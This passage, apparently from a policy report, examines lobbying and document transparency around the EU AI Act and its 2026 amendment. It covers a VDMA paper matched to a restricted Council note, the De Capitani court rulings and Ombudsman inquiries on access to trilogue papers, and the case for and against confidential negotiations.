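Lobbyists declare their own budgets and interests in the EU's Transparency Register. The Green member of Parliament Daniel Freund (2026) points out that registration is not legally mandatory and that there are no effective sanctions for bad data. However, an organisation must register to meet a commissioner. Mistakes in the register can also overstate lobbying. LobbyControl found 189 corporate entries of €1 million or more and considered at least 16 of them implausibly high.

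### A lobbying paper matched to a draft

One paper closely matches a restricted Council text. On 17 April 2026 the Presidency sent Coreper its five-part compromise on AI in regulated products. Five days later VDMA, the German machinery industry's association, sent a four-page reply to the German labour and economy ministries. The reply covers the same five points in the same order and repeats much of the Presidency's wording. VDMA may have got the compromise from an official, or from the press, since a copy watermarked by the news service Table.Briefings is online.

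| VDMA's request, 22 April | Council of the EU note, 17 April | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Move machinery to Section B of Annex I | One possible further concession | Adopted |
| Use delegated acts to switch off duplicated requirements | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |
| Let a more specific product law override the AI Act automatically | A Commission act needed first | A Commission act needed first |
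| Let manufacturers keep their choice of how to have a product checked | Included | Included |

(Some summaries, such as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, still refer to implementing acts in the final law. The Commission's statement in the minutes published by the Council of the EU refers to delegated acts.)

VDMA got three of these four requests, but two of the three were already in the Presidency's note. The note listed machinery as an example of a law that could be moved, and Parliament had demanded the transfer of all twelve product laws. The third, the switch to delegated acts, was not in the draft VDMA was answering. Parliament is the more likely source of that change because it usually prefers delegated acts. The Presidency was also still proposing implementing acts on 30 April, eight days after VDMA wrote.

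The paper did not have an immediate effect on the Council either. Coreper met on the day VDMA sent it, and Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported the next morning that member states had rejected any weakening of the rules. The German government was more sympathetic. Chancellor Merz told German chief executives in April, "I will push to ease the regulatory burden in the EU on AI", according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Other lobbyists also appealed to the German government. On 23 April the digital associations BVDW and eco wrote to Merz and the digital minister about the negotiations (*Jetzt handeln, um KI-Anwendung in Deutschland zu stärken!*, 2026).

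Siemens and the Dutch company ASML had also called for the exclusion of machinery, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. Because so many others asked for the same change, VDMA's contribution cannot be separated from theirs. Industry pressure as a whole plausibly helped, because it gave Germany a reason to keep pushing after Coreper had refused.

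The public could not examine VDMA's paper before ministers adopted the amendment on 29 June. The German parliament's lobby register did not list the paper in its entry of that day (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens*, 2026). The paper appears in the version of 30 June.

### Industry's case for being heard

Industry replies that legislators cannot write workable technical rules without the people who build the products. VDMA's paper gives this argument some support. In it, VDMA pointed out that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define "safety component" differently. It proposed adding the Machinery Regulation's condition, that the product must be able to work without the component, to the AI Act's definition. A manufacturer applying both laws would notice this mismatch sooner than an official who handles telecommunications files.

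ZVEI, the electrical industry's association, similarly argues in its *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026) that the AI Act's requirements are hard to apply to regulated products because most of the standards are missing and too few organisations are authorised to check the products. Companies waiting for a certificate are well placed to report such a shortage.

Other claims need more checking, such as the statement in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) that moving machinery saves a typical smaller manufacturer "up to €600,000" in its first year. This figure is an upper limit, and the association that calculated it has members who benefit from the change. An official could test it by asking for the underlying costs and comparing them with figures from safety inspectors or trade unions, who know where machines injure people. That comparison is harder when four in five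 people at a workshop come from companies, and when the other side sees industry's paper only after the law has passed.

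## What the public can see and when

VDMA seems to have known the contents of a restricted note on the AI amendment within five days of its date. The public has a legal right to request such papers, and the EU's General Court has repeatedly ruled that Parliament or the Council refused a request without good enough reasons. But an institution can take three weeks to reply, and the Council's notes on the AI Act were dated only six to twelve days before the trilogues they were written for, so a reply can arrive after the trilogue has taken place.

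### The right to ask

Regulation 1049/2001 gives every EU citizen, and every person or organisation based in the EU, the right to see documents held by Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The institution has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 in exceptional cases, such as a request for a very long document. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and the same time limits apply. After that, the applicant can go to the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, whose findings do not bind the institutions.

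The most important exception for trilogues is in Article 4(3). An institution that has not yet taken its decision must refuse access if disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The courts interpret this narrowly. The institution must explain how releasing the particular document would cause harm, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical.

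The Council could not refuse a request for an AI Act document simply because police use of facial recognition is a sensitive subject. It would have to explain what in the document was sensitive and what harm would result from releasing it. The LIMITE marking governs how officials distribute a document and is not a ground for refusal.

### The fourth column of trilogue tables

Much of the case law comes from requests by Emilio De Capitani, a former secretary of Parliament's civil liberties committee. In April 2015 he asked Parliament for the tables from all its ongoing trilogues. Parliament replied that this would be too much work, so he limited the request to justice, home affairs and data protection. Parliament found seven tables and released five in full. It withheld the fourth column of the other two, which were on the EU police agency Europol. That column contained draft compromises and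 the Presidency's first reactions to Parliament's amendments.

Parliament argued that police cooperation was sensitive, that publicity would put pressure on its negotiators, and that the Presidency would become more wary of sharing information. It also relied on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", and stressed that its refusal was temporary. The Council and the Commission went further and asked the court to presume that the fourth column is confidential in every ongoing trilogue.

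De Capitani won his case in the EU General Court, *De Capitani v European Parliament* (2018). The judges refused to create such a presumption and found no evidence for the harm Parliament feared. They considered public reaction to a draft compromise part of democratic life, and thought people could understand that a draft may change. Negotiators could also still exchange ideas privately before anyone entered text in the table. The judges did not accept that a temporary refusal was harmless, since trilogues lasted seven to twelve months on average, according to De Capitani's uncontested figure.

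The ruling covers only documents that someone has requested, and it does not give anyone a right to follow the talks directly. The institutions can still refuse access to a legislative document if they properly justify the refusal.

### Working party papers

In October 2020 De Capitani asked the Council for papers from its company law working party on a law requiring multinational companies to disclose where they pay tax. The Council released seven documents and withheld seven others, mostly tables of governments' comments and proposed amendments. It argued that the talks were difficult and unfinished, and that publishing frank exchanges would damage trust between governments.

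In *De Capitani v Council* (2023), the EU General Court found the Council's reasons for refusing access too general, because they could apply to almost any legislative paper in a working party. The Council had also argued that corporate tax was a sensitive subject, but the court found that strong public interest in it was a reason for wider access.

De Capitani had also argued that the exception for unfinished decisions no longer applied to any legislative documents, because the EU treaties now require Parliament and the Council to legislate in public. The judges disagreed, holding that the treaty rule covers meetings and that access to documents remains subject to limits set by regulation. De Capitani told Agence Europe, in *EU Council must grant access on request to documents*, that he had "mixed feelings" because people would still have to ask for documents.

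A third ruling followed in October 2025. De Capitani had requested 33 working documents in March 2023, and the Council had released 27 in full and three in part. The dispute was over two compilations of governments' comments on migration laws. In *Emilio De Capitani v Council of the European Union* (2025), the EU General Court again annulled the refusal, but held that the right of access does not include a right to have documents published in the Council's register. The Council can therefore send a document to one applicant without putting it online.

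The 2025 ruling also suggests that the court might have upheld a more carefully written refusal. France, supporting the Council, told the court that the papers listed some governments' "red lines" and described weaknesses in a fingerprint database. The judges could not consider these arguments because the Council had not included them in its decision. They thought the Council could have described the papers' content and context without revealing governments' positions.

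| | Europol tables | Company tax papers | Migration papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | April 2015 | October 2020 | March 2023 |
| Final refusal | July 2015 | January 2021 | July 2023 |
| Release | After the law was finished | 13 days after the trilogue deal | About four months after adoption |
| Ruling | March 2018 | January 2023 | October 2025 |

De Capitani won each case more than two years after his request, too late for the papers to help anyone influence the law. The court decided the 2018 case anyway because Parliament was likely to use the same arguments again, and the 2023 case because the Council had released the papers too late for the public debate De Capitani wanted to start. Other applicants have won similar cases. Kyriazis reports in *ClientEarth v Council* that the court also annulled a refusal to release papers to ClientEarth and the legal scholar Päivi Leino-Sandberg.

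### When the Council can keep its strategy secret

The Council's notes to Coreper contain both wording agreed with Parliament and concessions the Council might still make. When handling a complaint about car emissions rules, the Ombudsman treated the two differently.

A complainant asked for trilogue papers in November 2020, during the talks. The Council withheld parts of six tables, and the Ombudsman's staff inspected the full versions. The withheld passages, which Parliament had not seen, listed the Council's red lines, possible compromises and instructions to the Presidency. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the Council of the EU’s refusal*, dated October 2021, the Council was entitled to withhold its negotiating strategy on points that were still open, but should in principle release it once negotiators reached a provisional compromise on them.

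During the inquiry the Council found three more tables, which it had shared with Parliament. The Ombudsman proposed releasing these in full, and the Council agreed.

Under this approach, the green rows in the AI Act's September 2023 table should have been available on request during the talks. Options A to D in the note of 30 April 2026 could have stayed secret until negotiators settled the dispute over product laws a week later. The tables of national comments are harder to classify because they can reveal red lines but are also the kind of working paper the court dealt with in 2023 and 2025.

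### What the Ombudsman proposed and the institutions adopted

All these cases began with a request for a document. In 2016 the European Ombudsman examined what the institutions should publish without being asked. The Ombudsman's staff inspected the files of two completed trilogues and held a public consultation, in which most respondents wanted more openness.

In the resulting proposals, the Ombudsman accepted that the institutions might wait until after the talks to publish four-column tables, because outsiders could mistake an early concession, made in the hope of a later return, for a final position. The court went further on this point in 2018, holding that people could ask for the same tables during the talks.

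In a second inquiry, the Ombudsman examined the Council's working parties and Coreper. In 2018 the Ombudsman found maladministration because the Council did not systematically record which governments took which positions and used the LIMITE marking too widely. Parliament backed the findings in January 2019. The recording failure matters for the AI Act because a right of access to documents is of little use for finding out who asked for a change if nobody wrote it down.

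Governments disagreed about how open the Council should be. In June 2019, *Increasing transparency & accountability* (Council of the EU, 2019), a joint paper by Estonia, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Sweden, called for more openness. Finland tested wider publication during its Presidency later that year, and Croatia continued the practice. The member states' ambassadors made it permanent without discussion on 14 July 2020, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council formalises its new transparency policy*.

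The policy itself, the Council of the EU's *Strengthening legislative transparency* (2020), covers only some of what the Ombudsman wanted:

| Document | Ombudsman's proposal, 2016 | Council's policy, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening positions | Publish before trilogues begin | Published |
| Table with draft compromises | Publish as soon as possible after the talks | Only a version with the opening positions |
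| Trilogue agendas | Publish a summary before or soon after each meeting | Not on the list |
| Names of politically responsible negotiators | Publish | Not on the list |
| Final compromise | Publish as soon as possible after the talks | Published after Coreper has examined it |

The omission of agendas and names was probably deliberate. A 2019 discussion paper from the Council of the EU had suggested that the Council should not consider publishing trilogue agendas and participant lists on its own initiative. An earlier draft of the policy also left the practice on revised mandates unchanged, according to a Council text. The policy therefore covers the Council's opening mandates for the AI Act and its amendment, but not the concessions that Coreper authorised in 2023 and April 2026.

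The institutions have also been slow to create the joint database of legislative papers that they promised in 2016. In May 2023 Parliament's staff told the Ombudsman that work was continuing but it was too early to say which documents the database would contain. *Reasserting Transparency Standards in EU Legislative Procedures*, El Harch's note on the 2025 ruling, argues that the Council still treats confidentiality as its normal practice. Judges can annul a refusal, but they cannot order the Council to change how it keeps or publishes its records.

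### A late answer from Parliament

Parliament has been more open than the Council since the 2018 ruling. Its staff said in 2023 that it had not refused access to documents from legislative negotiations since 2018. But an answer can still come too late for the applicant to use the document.

In early 2022 someone asked Parliament for the latest trilogue table on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the market power of large online platforms. Parliament mistakenly failed to identify the right document in its first reply. When the applicant asked again, Parliament consulted the Council and the Commission, one of which had reservations about releasing the table before the talks ended. They replied on 24 and 25 March. Parliament's lawyers took until 6 April to check the draft decision, and by then negotiators had reached a deal.

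Parliament's staff said in a European Ombudsman meeting report (2023) that the applicant had encouraged others on social media to request the same papers, and that Parliament received 65 requests about this one law when it was short of staff. They also said that the deadlines dated from before trilogues became the main place for negotiating laws, and were very tight for long technical documents.

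This explains the delay, but 65 requests for much the same papers are also a good argument for putting those papers online. The staff said routinely publishing all such tables would need a political decision by Parliament's leadership. In July 2023, 16 months after the deal, the Ombudsman found maladministration in how Parliament had handled the request.

### When the AI papers came out

The table shows when the institution would have had to reply if a researcher had requested each of the AI notes on the day it was written, assuming no extension and ignoring public holidays.

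| Note | Trilogue it prepared | Reply due | Earliest known sign of the note elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2023 | 2–3 October | 16 October | Austria's parliament received it the same day |
| 17 October 2023 | 24 October | 7 November | Euractiv saw it before the trilogue |
| 24 November 2023 | 6–8 December | 15 December | Austria's parliament probably received it on 27 November |
| 28 November 2023 | 6–8 December | 19 December | Austria's parliament received it the same day |
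| 17 April 2026 | 28 April | 8 May | VDMA answered its five points on 22 April |
| 30 April 2026 | 6 May | 21 May | None known |

In all six cases, the Council could have met the legal deadline and still replied after the trilogue. The researcher would also have needed to know that the note existed.

The dates when the Council officially released these notes are harder to establish. Its document server now offers copies of the notes of 25 September and 17 October 2023 and of 30 April 2026, all still marked LIMITE. The copies show when officials wrote the notes, but not when the public could first open them. Release probably came after the trilogues, though no release date confirms this. The 2020 policy does not provide for immediate publication of such notes, and the Council opened the migration papers only after the laws had passed.

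Some of the notes also went to national parliaments. Austria's parliamentary register lists the September note, with the date of receipt and the Coreper meeting it was written for. It also lists two of the November notes, both for Coreper's meeting on 1 December, and dates one Tuesday 28 November and the other Monday 27 November. The latter is probably the note that the Presidency had dated the previous Friday. Later versions followed on 30 November and 1 December.

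The entries show that Austrian members of parliament could have questioned their government before the December trilogue, but not that the public could read the notes, since a parliament can receive a document that hasn't been published. Outsiders can still use the entries to learn that a document exists and find its number, which makes it easier to request.

The Danish parliament posted a restricted Council of the EU note about AI on its EU website. The note, dated 26 January 2024, was written for Coreper's approval of the final text. The site does not show when the note was posted, so it is unclear whether Danish readers could see it before Coreper's decision on 2 February.

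Leaks were faster than official publication. Euractiv reported on the October 2023 note, including its plans for foundation models, before the trilogue of 24 October. The full negotiating table leaked in January 2024, before Coreper approved the deal. Specialist news services also obtained papers on the 2026 amendment, although it is unclear when the April compromise went online.

The 2026 amendment moved so quickly that official requests for documents were almost useless. Negotiators held their first trilogue on 26 March and announced a deal on 7 May. If someone requested papers at the start, received a refusal after 15 working days and immediately asked the institution to reconsider, it could have taken until 7 May to answer. The original AI Act's trilogues took six months, long enough for a determined applicant to obtain an early version of the table.

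### The case for keeping talks confidential

Confidentiality lets negotiators make conditional offers. For example, a government might accept a strict testing rule if Parliament accepts a later start date. If only the first half of the offer becomes public, the government faces criticism for a concession it has not committed to. Negotiators who expect this may offer less.

The 30 April note shows the risk of disclosure before a trilogue. In it, the Presidency asked governments whether they could accept moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. If Parliament's negotiators had read this before the trilogue, they would have had little reason to settle for less. Parliament does not share its own strategy with the Council, so disclosure would have helped only Parliament.

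In the 2025 case, the Council also argued that publishing a government's comments could embarrass that government later. A government that criticises the Council's position in a working party may go on to hold the Presidency and have to defend that position against Parliament. This is a real difficulty, but voters also have an interest in knowing that their government changed sides.

More openness could also lead negotiators to return to less formal methods and stop writing things down, a concern the Ombudsman acknowledged in 2016. Researchers would then lose even the papers that the Council now releases late.

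### The case for openness

Some outside groups learn what is in a negotiating text before it is published. VDMA could comment on the April 2026 compromise before the trilogue, while a trade union or safety researcher without the same contacts may not have known what it contained. The Ombudsman argued in 2016 that lobbying is legitimate but becomes a problem when only well-connected groups have the information. Earlier publication would let all these groups comment on the same text, though their resources would still be unequal.

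Outsiders might also notice changes that negotiators overlook. In autumn 2023, the duty to tell users about an AI system's residual risks disappeared from a row that staff had marked as agreed. Publishing that row would have let someone ask why the duty had gone while negotiators could still restore it. It would not have revealed either side's strategy to the other, because both already knew the wording.

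Parliament says that its negotiators' reports to the committee already keep the public informed. It told the court in the 2018 case that these reports had no uniform format. Some were a few spoken words, and others went only to a closed meeting of the political groups' coordinators. *Transparency of EU informal trilogues through public feedback in the European Parliament* (Brandsma, 2019) found that negotiators reported little or nothing back on most trilogues.

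### Does openness harm negotiations?

There is little direct evidence that publishing draft compromises hinders negotiations. The Council's own 2020 policy note says of the Finnish trial that "no difficulties were encountered". But the trial covered opening positions and similar papers, which reveal no concessions, so it provides little evidence about the effect of publishing draft compromises.

The copyright directive is a closer test. In 2018, while talks were still under way, the Council released six tables it had shared with Parliament, and the directive became law the following year. The leak of the October 2023 note did not stop negotiators from agreeing on the classification of high-risk AI systems a week later. Press coverage of the note may still have helped opponents of the plan for foundation models organise, and France, Germany and Italy came out against that plan in November.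 But the three governments had also seen the note as members of the Council, so they could have objected without the leak.

These are individual cases, and nobody can observe how the same talks would have gone in public. The court rulings do not show that disclosure is harmless, because the judges found only that the institutions had not shown a risk of harm from particular documents.

There is better evidence for releasing agreed wording than for releasing strategy. If the institutions published the agreed wording after each trilogue, outsiders could react before the next one, and the Council could still keep its fallback options secret. This would have been useful in 2023, when weeks passed between most trilogues, but less so in 2026, when the final trilogue came eight days after the previous one.
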